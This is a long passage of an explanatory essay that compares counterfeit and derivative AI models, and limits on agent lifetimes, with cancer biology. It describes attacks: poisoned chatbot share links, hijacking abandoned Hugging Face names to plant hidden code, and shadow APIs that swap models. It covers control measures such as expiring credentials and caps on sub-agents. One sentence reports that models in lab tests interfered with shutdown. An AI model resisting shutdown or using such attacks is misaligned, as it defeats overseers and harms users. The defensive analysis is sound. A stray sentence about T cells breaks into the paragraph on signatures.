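Others have exploited trust in a developer's website. Since December 2025, attackers have got chatbots to write plausible instructions for fixing a computer, with a harmful command among the steps. They then shared the conversation through the chatbot's public links and bought advertisements leading to it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found such pages on ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. Victims saw a real page on a familiar site, so checking the address would not have revealed the attack.

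Someone can also take over a name that a developer has abandoned. Programs fetch models from Hugging Face by a two-part name, such as AlderCo/Alder. If AlderCo deletes its account, anybody can register the name AlderCo and upload a different model as AlderCo/Alder. Programs that still use the old name will then download the stranger's file. The switch is harder to notice if AlderCo first moved its models to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and those programs keep working. The redirection stops when a stranger registers the old name, and the programs then download the stranger's file instead of the real one.

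Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that registering an abandoned account name worked as an attack on Google's and Microsoft's platforms for running AI models. Both platforms still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each platform and uploaded a model containing hidden code, which gave them access to the computing environment when they deployed the model. They also found thousands of public software projects that depended on names anyone could claim. They don't report any criminal use of the method. Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment.

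Sellers can also attach a famous name to a hosted service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't operate. Most accept requests in OpenAI's standard format, so a customer can switch by changing one web address. The team found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 of the models offered by three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity check based on how a model answers chosen questions. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent, while the versions sold under its name scored around 37 percent.

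The identity check is probabilistic, and poor answers can have causes other than a swapped model. The team also chose popular services, so the failure rate may not apply to the other 14. Still, a drop this large means customers weren't getting the performance they paid for. Where a seller did substitute a cheaper model, that model may not have descended from the advertised one.

### Licences, signatures and verified publishers

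A derivative can also carry its parent's name honestly, and some licences require it to. Meta's licences for Llama 3 and later require anyone who distributes a model made from Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many other open models use, doesn't allow use of the developer's trademarks, except as needed to describe where the work came from. Under Apache, "Alder-Clinic, a fine-tune of Alder" is probably acceptable, while "Official Alder for Clinics" would imply the developer's endorsement. The MIT licence doesn't mention trademarks, so ordinary trademark law applies.

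Meta's naming rule helps users see where a model came from, but it also attaches Meta's brand to work that Meta hasn't checked. Someone who removed Llama 3's safeguards could follow the licence's naming rule while breaching its ban on harmful uses.

Digital signatures offer firmer evidence of who published a file. The developer computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. The developer then signs the list of hashes with a private key and publishes the matching public key. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the public key. A counterfeiter can copy the model's name and description but can't produce the signature without the private key. T cells lack this protection, since a tumour can make genuine PD-L1, a protein that healthy cells use to suppress T cell attacks.

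A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, since a criminal can sign malware with their own key. Fine-tuning changes the hashes, so the signature on Alder can't cover Alder-Clinic, and the firm that made Alder-Clinic has to sign its own version. Comparing the weights could show whether Alder-Clinic descends from Alder, but not whether Alder's developer approved it.

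A hosting site gives an account a verified publisher badge after confirming that the account belongs to the organisation it names, for example through the organisation's web domain. A badge helps only people who look for it, and many honest hobbyists don't have one. A program that fetches a model by name doesn't check for a badge. Saraf and Balassiano therefore advise developers to specify the exact version they want, so that a replacement under the same name fails to load. For sensitive uses, they recommend checking a model and then keeping a private copy. However, neither a fixed version nor a private copy receives later repairs automatically.

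None of these methods protects customers of a shadow API, because they receive only answers and never see the model file. They can check the service by comparing its answers with the official model's, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a service that passes could switch models later.

### What impostors could cost the parent

Suppose a genuine use of Alder is worth 1 unit to the user, while using an impostor costs 50, perhaps because it steals passwords. If a share q of all uses involves impostors and users can't tell the difference, the average use is worth

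(1 − q) × 1 − q × 50 = 1 − 51q

With no impostors, the average is 1. It falls to 0.49 when impostors make up 1 percent of uses, and to −0.02 when they make up 2 percent. At 2 percent, a user who could not tell impostors from Alder would do better to avoid Alder. Alder's developer would lose those users even though 98 percent of uses went well and its own model had not changed.

The result depends heavily on the invented figure of 50 for the harm from an impostor. If the harm were only 10, the average use would stay worthwhile until impostors exceeded 9 percent. The example also assumes that users know the true share of impostors. In practice, one frightening news story might make them overestimate it, or they might never hear of the problem.

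The result also depends heavily on how well users spot impostors. With a 2 percent impostor share, 1,000 attempts include 980 genuine ones and 20 impostors. If users recognise and avoid 18 of the 20, the remaining two do 100 units of harm in total, and the average attempt is worth 0.88 units. The example also assumes an even spread of impostors over all uses, but the risk is much lower on the developer's own website than when downloading files from strangers. Worried users might therefore leave unofficial sources and keep using Alder, which could help the developer sell its hosted version.

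Direct evidence that impostors have damaged a parent's reputation is hard to find. Headlines in CyberScoop and elsewhere linked Grok and Mixtral to criminal tools, and the OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) logged the case as an AI incident. Neither the news coverage nor the OECD entry measured whether people trusted or used the models less afterwards. Zhang and colleagues state that shadow APIs damage official providers' reputations, but they tested the services' performance, not customers' opinions. Their medical exam result suggests one way the damage could happen, since a researcher who used a shadow API might publish a poor score for the official model without having tested it. They did not rerun the published studies to check how often this had happened.

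The best indirect evidence comes from *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024). In its first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In another, it followed normal procedure. When the assistant was a chatbot, readers of the first version judged chatbot assistants in general more likely to behave immorally than readers of the second did. The effect was similar for human assistants. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. The bad act still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but not of humans.

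The experiments recorded people's opinions right after they read about an imaginary event, and didn't compare brands. They suggest that every AI company would get some of the blame for an impostor. Trust in AI would then work like the shared pool in a public goods game, so each developer would have less reason to pay for policing its own name. To measure the damage to one parent, researchers could track its users before and after an impersonation is exposed and compare the trend with that of similar models that hadn't been impersonated.

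### Applying the four-part test

| Case | Altered descendant of the parent? | What it takes | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT on Grok | No, only a new prompt | Computing and abilities | Misuse of a hosted service |
| WormGPT on Mixtral | Probably | Published weights | Misuse of an open model |
| Storm-2139 | No sign of one | Customers' paid accounts | Theft |
| Fake Privacy Filter | No | Name and description | Counterfeiting |
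| Reused model name | Depends on the uploaded file | Name and existing links to it | Counterfeiting |
| Shadow APIs | Unknown where the identity check failed | Name and compatible software | Counterfeiting, where the seller swapped the model |

The Mixtral service comes closest on ancestry and inheritance, and it may also meet the third condition if customers paid for it because of the fine-tuning. But its operator took nothing more from Mistral AI after downloading the weights, and nobody has shown that the company was harmed. Storm-2139 did harm a system that it drew on, but it didn't use an altered model. In the documented cases, it seems that the people who depend most on a developer's infrastructure run the parent model unchanged, while those who change the weights can manage without the developer.

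Reused names fail for a different reason. An attacker could take the real Alder, add a hidden flaw and upload it under Alder's abandoned name. The result would descend from Alder, and later copies would inherit the flaw. But an unflawed copy under that name would attract just as many downloads, so the flaw doesn't help the model spread, and the third condition isn't met.

An honestly labelled derivative is a better candidate for a cancer-like variant than a counterfeit. A harmful fine-tune with "Llama" in its name belongs to the Llama family and draws on a name that thousands of other models share. If people copied the fine-tune because of the harmful change, and the resulting scandal drove users away from the whole family, the fine-tune would meet all four conditions. Evidence that such a scandal has happened is missing.

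A developer could also create the conditions for a cancer-like variant by accident. Suppose Alder's developer lets customers publish fine-tunes on its servers under an "Alder Verified" label, and automatically runs more copies of the popular ones. One customer's fine-tune answers requests that the others refuse, so it gains users and the system starts more copies. Hospitals respond by cancelling their contracts for every Alder model. The variant would resemble a tumour in that it inherited Alder's name and servers, multiplied because of how it differed from the other variants, and harmed the whole Alder family.

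Mimicry is a closer biological comparison than cancer for the impostors people have found. The bluestriped fangblenny, a small reef fish, can take on the colours of a young cleaner wrasse, which eats parasites off larger fish. When a larger fish lets the fangblenny come near, it bites. The fangblenny doesn't descend from the wrasse, and its mimicry works best when fangblennies are rare compared with real cleaners, because fish learn to be wary. An impostor of Alder faces the same limit, since it runs out of victims if users abandon the name.

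Counterfeiting is an even better comparison, because people choose the name, the target and the timing, and because it points to the right defences. The harmful code in the fake Privacy Filter was in a file separate from the weights, and the quickest way to expose the fake was to ask whether OpenAI had published it. An investigator who treated it as a cancer might instead have examined its weights for signs of descent from OpenAI's model.

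## Programmed cell death, limits on cell division and bounded lifetimes for agents

A body can stop many dangerous cells without predicting which would become cancers. A badly damaged cell usually destroys itself, and most cells can divide only a limited number of times. Engineers have borrowed the idea of self-destruction for software, and some common limits on AI agents resemble the limit on cell division. An operator can give an agent access that expires, wipe its memory every few weeks or cap the number of other agents it may start, without knowing whether that agent has drifted.

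### How a damaged cell destroys itself

The protein p53 links damage to cell death. A healthy cell makes p53 constantly, but another protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction almost as quickly, so little builds up. When DNA breaks, enzymes that respond to the break attach phosphate groups to p53. According to *Therapy-Induced Senescence (TIS) and SASP*, this changes p53's shape so that MDM2 binds to it less easily, and p53 accumulates.

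*Breathing new insights into the role of mutant p53 in lung cancer* (Chen, Ashwood and colleagues, 2024) describes how the protein p53 triggers cell death. Four p53 molecules join into a complex that attaches to DNA and can switch on about 500 genes. Two of those genes produce the proteins PUMA and NOXA, which block a group of survival proteins that normally restrain two others, BAX and BAK. Once free, BAX and BAK make holes in the outer membrane of the mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the cell's energy. The protein cytochrome c then leaks out and activates a chain of enzymes, the caspases, which take the cell apart.

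p53 can also halt division by switching on a gene called *p21*. If the halt is permanent, the cell becomes senescent, meaning that it stays alive but never divides again.

Chen and colleagues report p53 mutations in about half of human cancers. Other cancers keep p53 but make too much MDM2 or too many survival proteins. Even one faulty copy of the p53 gene can do harm, because p53 molecules work in groups of four. If half the molecules are faulty and they combine at random, only one group in 16 has four normal molecules. People who inherit one faulty copy have about a 50 percent chance of cancer by age 35 and about a 90 percent chance over their lifetime.

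Apoptosis provides only part of this protection. In experiments that Chen and colleagues review, all the mice without p53 developed tumours within 280 days. Mice that had p53 but lacked PUMA, NOXA and p21 had no spontaneous tumours after 450 days, although p53 could no longer trigger apoptosis or permanent arrest by its main routes. Its other effects, including DNA repair, must therefore provide much of the protection. Apoptosis seems to matter more once a driver mutation is present, since losing PUMA sped up lymphomas in mice that already had an overactive growth gene. An engineer who copied only apoptosis would leave out much of what makes p53 effective.

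### How a cell line runs out of divisions

In 1961 the American anatomist Leonard Hayflick found that normal human fetal cells divide only about 40 to 60 times in a laboratory dish. This replicative limit, called the Hayflick limit, comes from the telomeres at the ends of chromosomes, which shorten with each division because the enzymes that copy DNA can't copy the very end. *A Review of Telomere Attrition in Cancer and Aging* puts the loss at 50 to 200 base pairs (letters of DNA) per division. If a telomere has 5,000 base pairs to spare and loses 100 each time, the cells stop dividing after 50 rounds.

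*The multistep path to replicative senescence onset* explains that once a telomere becomes too short, it no longer protects the end of its chromosome, and the cell responds to the exposed end as if it were broken DNA. p53 and another brake protein, Rb, then stop the cell from dividing, so the limit works without anything in the cell counting divisions.

The enzyme telomerase can rebuild telomeres, but most human body cells switch it off around birth. Adding telomerase to human connective-tissue cells is enough to make them divide indefinitely in a dish. Most cancers switch it back on, often through mutations next to one of its genes. According to *Telomeres and aging*, the remaining 10 to 15 percent of cancers lengthen their telomeres through a DNA repair process that copies existing telomere sequences.

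A replicative limit only weakly restricts how many cells one cell can produce. Fifty doublings turn one cell into about 1.1 quadrillion, some 30 times as many cells as a human body contains. The limit restrains real tumours partly because many of their cells die, so reaching a given size takes more rounds of division.

### Why elephants don't get far more cancer than mice

If every cell carries some risk, animals with more cells should get more cancer. In 1977 the British epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet don't get vastly more cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates how large the difference ought to be. If each cell has a chance p of becoming cancerous, an animal with C cells gets at least one cancer with probability

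1 − (1 − p)^C

If p is one in a million, the probability is about 1 percent for 10,000 cells, 63 percent for a million and 95 percent for three million. Real animals have far more cells, so p must be much lower, and lower still in large species.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, studied post-mortem records from 263 species, found that larger species get more cancer, and concluded that the paradox is false. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto's paradox allows for some increase, as long as it is far smaller than the number of cells predicts. The critics seem right, because Simons reads Butler's results as a rise in cancer from about 2.5 to 7 percent while body mass grows roughly 3,000-fold. Butler and colleagues also estimate that the Asian elephant has the cancer rate expected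 of an animal a tenth of its size.

Within a species, where individuals have much the same defences, larger individuals get more cancer, as expected. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that taller people get more cancer than shorter ones. Large species have presumably evolved better defences, and Armitage and Doll's formula shows that a small improvement might be enough. In the earlier example, where each change had a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, requiring seven changes instead of six would cut the incidence at age 60 by a factor of 100. That would more than offset an elephant having perhaps 60 times as many cells as a person.

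Elephants have about 20 extra copies of the p53 gene, most or all of them incomplete, and their cells undergo more apoptosis than human cells after the same damage. Preston, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*, put the most active extra copy into human cancer cells. Its shortened protein moved to the mitochondria, attached to BAX and triggered apoptosis without switching on the genes that p53 usually activates, even in cells with no p53 of their own. A human p53 cut to the same length worked about as well, and full-length elephant p53 worked better. The extra copy may therefore help by adding to the total amount of p53 rather than by doing anything unusual.

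Because Preston and colleagues used human cells, their results don't show how much the extra copies protect elephants. The evidence that elephants rarely get cancer is also limited. Preston and colleagues cite a study that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants, but a true rate of 8 percent would give that result about one time in 20. For Asian elephants, Compton and colleagues cite estimates from 0.4 to 14.6 percent.

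Firms that run many agents face the same problem of scale. If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a serious fault, a firm with 100 agents would see one about every 27 years on average, and a firm with 100,000 agents would see one every ten days.

### From apoptotic computing to expiring access

Roy Sterritt, a computer scientist at Ulster University, has worked since 2002 on what he calls apoptotic computing, in which programs are built to self-destruct. He and Mike Hinchey, who worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, suggested it for self-managing software agents in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*. Sterritt applied the idea to spacecraft in *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions*.

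Part of the motivation came from an accident with email. Network operators shut down a computer and, a few years later, gave its old name to a new machine. The new machine then received messages up to three years old, which other computers had been holding. Michael Greenberg and colleagues worried that a program that moves between computers could also arrive years late, with valid credentials, and, for example, install an outdated upgrade. Such a program could do damage because it had outlived its purpose, even if it was neither faulty nor hostile.

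Sterritt distinguishes between programs that stop when they receive a signal and programs that stop unless they keep receiving permission to continue. He prefers the second kind, "death by default", for dangerous settings, because a stop signal might not arrive and an adaptive robot could learn to ignore it. Many cells likewise die if their neighbours stop sending survival signals. In one NASA mission concept, 1,000 small spacecraft would explore the asteroid belt, and a lead craft would withdraw permission from any that malfunctioned. NASA's *Autonomic and Apoptotic Highly Distributed System* offers the technology for use on Earth too, including in cloud computing. With death by default, however, an attacker can shut down healthy programs by blocking the permission signals.

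Operators of AI agents can set limits of both kinds with ordinary software.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring credential | A set time, such as an hour | The service that accepts the credential | The agent, its memory and its other access |
| Session limit | A set number of steps, or a time or spending limit | The program that runs the agent | Saved notes and files, and anything the agent started elsewhere |
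| Memory expiry | A note's age or lack of use | The memory software | Newer notes, and summaries made from the old one |
| Restart from a clean copy | A date in a schedule | The operator's control program | Shared databases, sent messages and outside copies |
| Cap on sub-agents | A request for one agent too many | The program that launches agents | Sub-agents already running |
| Model retirement | The developer's decision | The developer, on its own servers | Archived weights, downloaded copies and derivatives |

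An expiring credential is the closest equivalent to a cell's death by default. The outside service that issues the credential can refuse to renew it even if someone has copied the agent to another computer. Short-lived keys would also reduce the resale value of stolen access. But expiry doesn't limit an agent that can renew its own credential without anyone's approval.

Whatever persists after agents are shut down can matter more than the limit on their lifetimes. For example, restarting the agents daily would have done little to stop the July attack on Hugging Face as long as their message board stayed up.

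### Memories that expire

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes SSGM (Stability and Safety Governed Memory), a framework for agents that edit their own notes. It places software between the agent and its memory. The software rejects any new note that contradicts a protected set of core facts. When the agent looks something up, the software returns only fresh notes that the user is allowed to see.

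A note's freshness, w, depends on the number of days d since the agent last used it:

w = exp(−(d / η)^κ)

Here η sets how long notes last and κ sets whether they fade mostly early or late. With η = 30 and κ = 1, a note's freshness falls to 0.2 after 48 days. If the threshold is 0.2, the software then deletes or archives the note.

The surgery's agent kept using the note that led it to waive fees too freely. Each use restarts the clock, so under this rule that note would never expire, while a note about an allergy that matters once a year would expire. Counting from the day the agent wrote each note would eventually remove the fee note, but it would also remove useful old ones.

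SSGM's permanent log of original events offers better protection. The software regularly corrects the agent's working notes against this log, which would still show that the first patient missed her appointment because her bus broke down. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T updates could reach T × ε. Correcting the notes every N updates limits the total error to about N × ε. With 1,000 updates and a correction every 50, the worst case is 20 times smaller.

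The calculation assumes that each correction leaves only a small, fixed error. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because a language model that rebuilt the notes could leave out the bus again. Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a design to be tested and report no experiments. They warn that its checks could slow an agent down and that strict rules could block genuine changes, such as a new address. A permanent log would also be a problem for any business that must delete personal data on request.

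### Counting an agent's descendants

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Suppose each agent may start ten, and the operator allows three generations. The first agent can then have 10 sub-agents, which start 100, which start 1,000, for a total of 1,110 descendants. With b sub-agents each and g generations, the total is

b + b² + … + b^g

Allowing only two generations reduces the total to 110, and allowing each agent five sub-agents for three generations reduces it to 155. Like the Hayflick limit on cell division, a cap on generations still permits large numbers of descendants.

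An operator who wants to keep the total number of agents small should cap that total directly or give the first agent a fixed budget to divide among its descendants. If the budget is 1,000 units of computing time and every agent needs at least 20, there can't be more than 50 agents in total. A cap of 50 agents running at once is much looser. If each agent runs for an hour and is then replaced, 1,200 will have run in a day.

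The program that launches agents also has to count their generations. If each agent reported its own generation number, one that reported zero would get a full new allowance, much as telomerase lets a cell line divide more times.

### How often to reset an agent

Suppose the surgery restarts its booking agent from a clean copy every L days. After each restart, the expected daily harm from drift grows by q units a day, so it adds up to qL² / 2 over the whole period. Each restart costs c units in downtime and staff time. The average daily cost is

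qL / 2 + c / L

Waiting longer raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

L = √(2c / q)

With q = 0.02 and c = 4, the best interval is 20 days.

| Days between resets | Harm per day | Reset cost per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
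| 80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The surgery doesn't need to find the best interval exactly, since resetting twice or half as often raises the total by only a quarter. This tolerance helps because q is hard to estimate, and the memory experiments described earlier were too short to measure it over months of work.

Harm may also begin suddenly, as it did with Shao and colleagues' customer service agent, but the formula can still describe the average. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a collapse that causes 20 units of harm a day until the next reset, expected daily harm again grows by about 0.02 units each day over the first few weeks.

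### The trade-off between cancer and ageing

Bodies face a similar trade-off. Senescent cells can't form a tumour themselves, but they accumulate with age and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. Other cells must divide to replace them, which gives cancerous mutants a chance to spread.

Michaels and Mahadevan (2022), in *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer*, model competition among cells that vary in vigour and in how much of it they spend on the body. Mutations can reduce either. Cells with no vigour are senescent and don't multiply, while cells that stop cooperating are cancerous and multiply fastest. Strong competition removes senescent cells but favours cancerous ones, while weak competition holds back cancerous cells but lets senescent ones build up. The body stays in good condition longest at an intermediate level of competition, unless cooperation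 slows the multiplication of healthy cells too much, in which case no competition is best.

The model uses simple assumptions and rates chosen mainly for illustration, so it can't show which level of competition is best in a real tissue. In the model, even the best level only delays decline, because harmful mutations never reverse and eventually no healthy cells remain.

An operator can restore an agent from an exact copy of the original file, whereas a body can only replace worn cells with descendants of other ageing cells. A reset therefore removes both kinds of accumulated change at once, but it also erases whatever the agent had learned.

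It may also help to act only when something has gone wrong. Mice with an overactive form of p53 get fewer tumours but age early. *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* notes that mice with extra copies of the p53 gene under normal control also resist cancer. These mice can age normally. A firm could similarly reset only the agents that fail a regular test, but it would miss any drift the test doesn't detect.

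### Objections to resets and limits

Resets remove good notes along with bad ones. If useful learning saves the surgery an extra 0.015 units with each passing day, net harm grows by only 0.005 units a day and the best interval doubles to 40 days. If the gains from learning grow faster than the harm from drift, regular resets do more harm than good. The surgery could keep a reviewed list of useful facts, such as which patients prefer mornings, and erase the rest. The reviewer would have to recognise harmful notes, though, because the next agent inherits anything left on the list.

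A clean copy may also have the original fault. If Alder-Clinic lost some of its safety training during fine-tuning, every restarted copy will have the same weakness. A constant harm of 1 unit a day would raise the minimum daily loss from 0.4 to 1.4, however often the agent is restarted. Resets can still help locate such a fault. If the bad behaviour returns in a new agent with an empty memory, the cause is probably in the weights, the system prompt or the surrounding software.

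Someone who downloads and alters a model can drop limits that its developer intended. Limits also favour any copy that escapes them, just as a cancer drug favours resistant cells. A hosted agent's limit should therefore be in a server or launch program that the agent can't change. This can be safer than the limits inside a cell, which the cell's own mutations can disable, because fine-tuning a model doesn't alter the rules on someone else's server. But if someone runs a model with its safeguards removed on a private computer, nobody else can enforce an expiry date on it.

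In some laboratory tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. This is a reason to have an agent's access expire by default instead of relying on the agent to stop itself.

Retiring a model doesn't require destroying it, a step some people object to. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have welfare of their own. A developer can keep the weights and still place limits on agents, because a stored file does nothing until someone runs it. This kind of retirement is closer to freezing a cell line than to apoptosis. The developer has to protect the stored weights from theft, but can also use them as an exact record of the parent when a suspicious derivative appears.

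## Reconstructing the ancestry of tumours and of AI models

Biologists infer a tumour's family tree from the mutations in its surviving cells. They have no stored original to compare these cells with, because the first cancer cell and nearly all of its early descendants died long ago.

### How mutations reveal a tumour's history

Researchers take pieces from several parts of a tumour and sequence the DNA in each. The machine reads each position many times, and the share of reads that contain a mutation indicates how many cells carry it. Two things complicate the count: each piece includes some healthy cells, and a mutation usually sits on only one of a cell's two copies of a chromosome. If a fraction p of the cells in a piece are cancerous, and a fraction f of those carry the mutation, then

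share of reads with the mutation = p × f / 2

If 70 percent of the cells are cancerous, a mutation found in 80 percent of the cancer cells should appear in 28 percent of reads, and a mutation found in half of the cancer cells should appear in 17.5 percent. Researchers reverse this calculation to estimate f, the fraction of cancer cells with a given mutation.

To turn the fractions into a tree, researchers usually assume that each mutation arises only once in a tumour and that no descendant loses it. Geneticists call this the infinite sites assumption. It is a reasonable starting point for single-letter changes to DNA. If 10,000 mutations fell at random among the genome's 3 billion positions, the expected number of positions hit twice would be about 0.02.

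Suppose mutation A is in 80 percent of the cancer cells and mutation B is in 50 percent. The two figures total 130 percent, so at least 30 percent of the cells must carry both. Under the assumption, all cells with a given mutation descend from the one cell where it arose, its founder. A cell with both mutations descends from both founders, so one founder must descend from the other. If B had come first, every cell with A would also have B, and A could not be more common than B. This reasoning, the nesting rule, shows that B arose in a cell that already had A.

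If 40 percent of a tumour's cells carry mutation A and 30 percent carry mutation B, the two groups need not overlap, so B could lie inside A's line or on a separate branch. A second piece of the tumour may show which. If A is more common than B in one piece and less common in the other, neither line can contain the other.

TRACERx, a British project that follows people with lung cancer from diagnosis, has applied this reasoning on a large scale. Its first main report, *Tracking the Evolution of Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (Jamal-Hanjani and colleagues, 2017), covered 327 pieces from 100 early-stage tumours. Driver mutations in genes such as *EGFR* and *TP53* were almost always on the trunk of the tree, so all the cancer cells had inherited them. More than three-quarters of the tumours also had later driver changes that only some of their cells carried, and a drug aimed at one of those changes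 would miss the cells without it. Patients whose tumour cells varied a lot in how many copies they had of parts of their chromosomes had about 4.9 times the rate of recurrence or death of patients whose tumour cells varied less, although this doesn't prove that the variation caused the worse outcomes.

Trees can also show when a cancer began to spread. Al Bakir and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of non-small cell lung cancer metastases in TRACERx*, studied 126 tumours that had spread. In a quarter of them, the line that spread had split off early, before a single clone last took over the whole original tumour. But when the team used only one sample from each original tumour, 83 percent of the late splits also looked early. Most of the cells in one sample may belong to a local clone, so that clone's mutations seem to be in every cancer cell. The secondary growth lacks those mutations,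 so it appears to have split off before a clone carrying them took over the tumour.

Lost mutations can also be misleading. Suppose every cancer cell starts with mutation A, and one cell then loses the stretch of chromosome that contains it. That cell also gains mutation B, and its descendants grow to 40 percent of the tumour. Sequencing finds A in 60 percent of the cells and B in the other 40 percent. The tree would show two separate branches, even though the cells with B descend from a cell with A. The same mutation can also arise more than once. The first TRACERx report found that different branches of the same tumour had independently gained extra copies of the same genes. Sequencing cells one at a time shows directly which mutations occur together, but it often misses mutations because a single cell contains so little DNA.

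### What uploaders declare

The simplest way to find a model's parent is to read its Hugging Face page, where uploaders can name the model they started from. Naming it is optional, and nobody checks the answer.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, analysed about 800,000 models on the site. About 36 percent had no model card, the page that describes a model, and more than a fifth had a card with no useful information about the model's origin. The team checked 500 of the remaining cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half named the immediate parent rather than only the original ancestor. At most about a fifth of all models therefore had a usable record of their parent.

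Records of ancestry can also break when a parent model disappears. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that 1,612 of 33,870 parent models were no longer on the site. One of them was a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and its disappearance broke 3,038 references to it.

### Comparing weights

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two independently trained models have unrelated weights even if they have the same internal layout. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance from the parent's. It also changes so many weights by such specific amounts that two people are very unlikely to produce the same changes independently. Weights are therefore better evidence of descent than behaviour is. Many people have separately removed models' refusals, so two models that never refuse need not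 be closely related.

The 2024 method, called MoTHer, starts by measuring the distance between every pair of models, averaged over their layers. Distance can't show which of two models came first, so the method also needs a cue to direction. It uses kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is affected by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

Here w is a weight and μ is the average weight. If half the weights are 1 and half are −1, the kurtosis is 1. If one weight in a hundred is changed to 5 or −5, in equal numbers, the kurtosis rises to about 4.7. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis tends to fall during fine-tuning, so the model with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then searches for the tree with the smallest total distance between linked models, adding a penalty for each link in which the parent has the lower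 kurtosis.

MoTHer correctly identified 83 to 100 percent of the links and their directions in four groups of 105 small vision models that the team had trained. But the user had to specify the kind of training each model had received, because kurtosis rises when a general-purpose model continues its broad training. The method did much worse on three real families from Hugging Face that the 2025 study used to test a replacement method.

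| Family | Guessing the most popular parent | MoTHer | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.0% | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.0% | 19.3% | 80.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 36.8% | 50.5% | 85.1% |

The newer method uses upload dates instead of kurtosis. In more than 400,000 recorded relationships, the parent had the earlier date 99.73 percent of the time. The method also assumes that compressed copies have no children, which was true of 99.41 percent of them. For the Llama family, this assumption mattered more than the dates. Without it, accuracy fell to 37 percent, because a compressed copy is almost as close to the parent's other descendants as the parent is.

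Both rules have exceptions. Someone with early access to a model could publish a derivative before the parent appears. A few popular compressed builds, like those from Unsloth, may have many children, though most compressed builds have none. The test also treated the uploaders' declarations as the correct answers, so it provides little evidence about models whose makers hide where they came from.

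Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that makes such comparisons quicker. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's file, compared with about 15 gigabytes for a whole 7-billion-parameter model, and compares samples of the weights with 37 known base models. In a test with 15 real models and eight possible parents, it named the right parent in all 13 cases that had one and reported no false matches in the other 107 pairings. The test was too small to show that errors are rare, because a tool that is right 80 percent of the time would get all 13 right about one time in 18.

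The tool also reports the typical similarity between unrelated models, because a similarity score is hard to interpret without that baseline. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied that Pangu came from Qwen. People argued over the number for days before someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. The score then looked much more suspicious, but no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

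An imitator can hide a model's origin by reordering its internal units so that it gives the same answers but its weights no longer match the parent's position by position. Reordering does not change some measurements, including the singular values of a matrix of weights, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), Bin Adil and Aamir use such measurements to distinguish models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series. They acknowledge that deliberate attacks have defeated methods that researchers had thought robust.

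Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. The new model may pick up abilities and faults from the old one without containing any of its weights.

### Comparing answers

When a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can't inspect its weights. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics to compare what models write. They give each model the same unfinished pieces of text and record how it continues them. A piece of text plays the part of a gene, and the possible continuations are its variants. If P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of each continuation in two models, then

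S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

distance = −ln S

The sums run over all the texts and continuations. Suppose there is only one text. The first model continues it with "the" 75% of the time and "a" 25% of the time, while the second uses each word half the time. S is then about 0.89 and the distance about 0.11. If the frequencies were identical, the distance would be zero.

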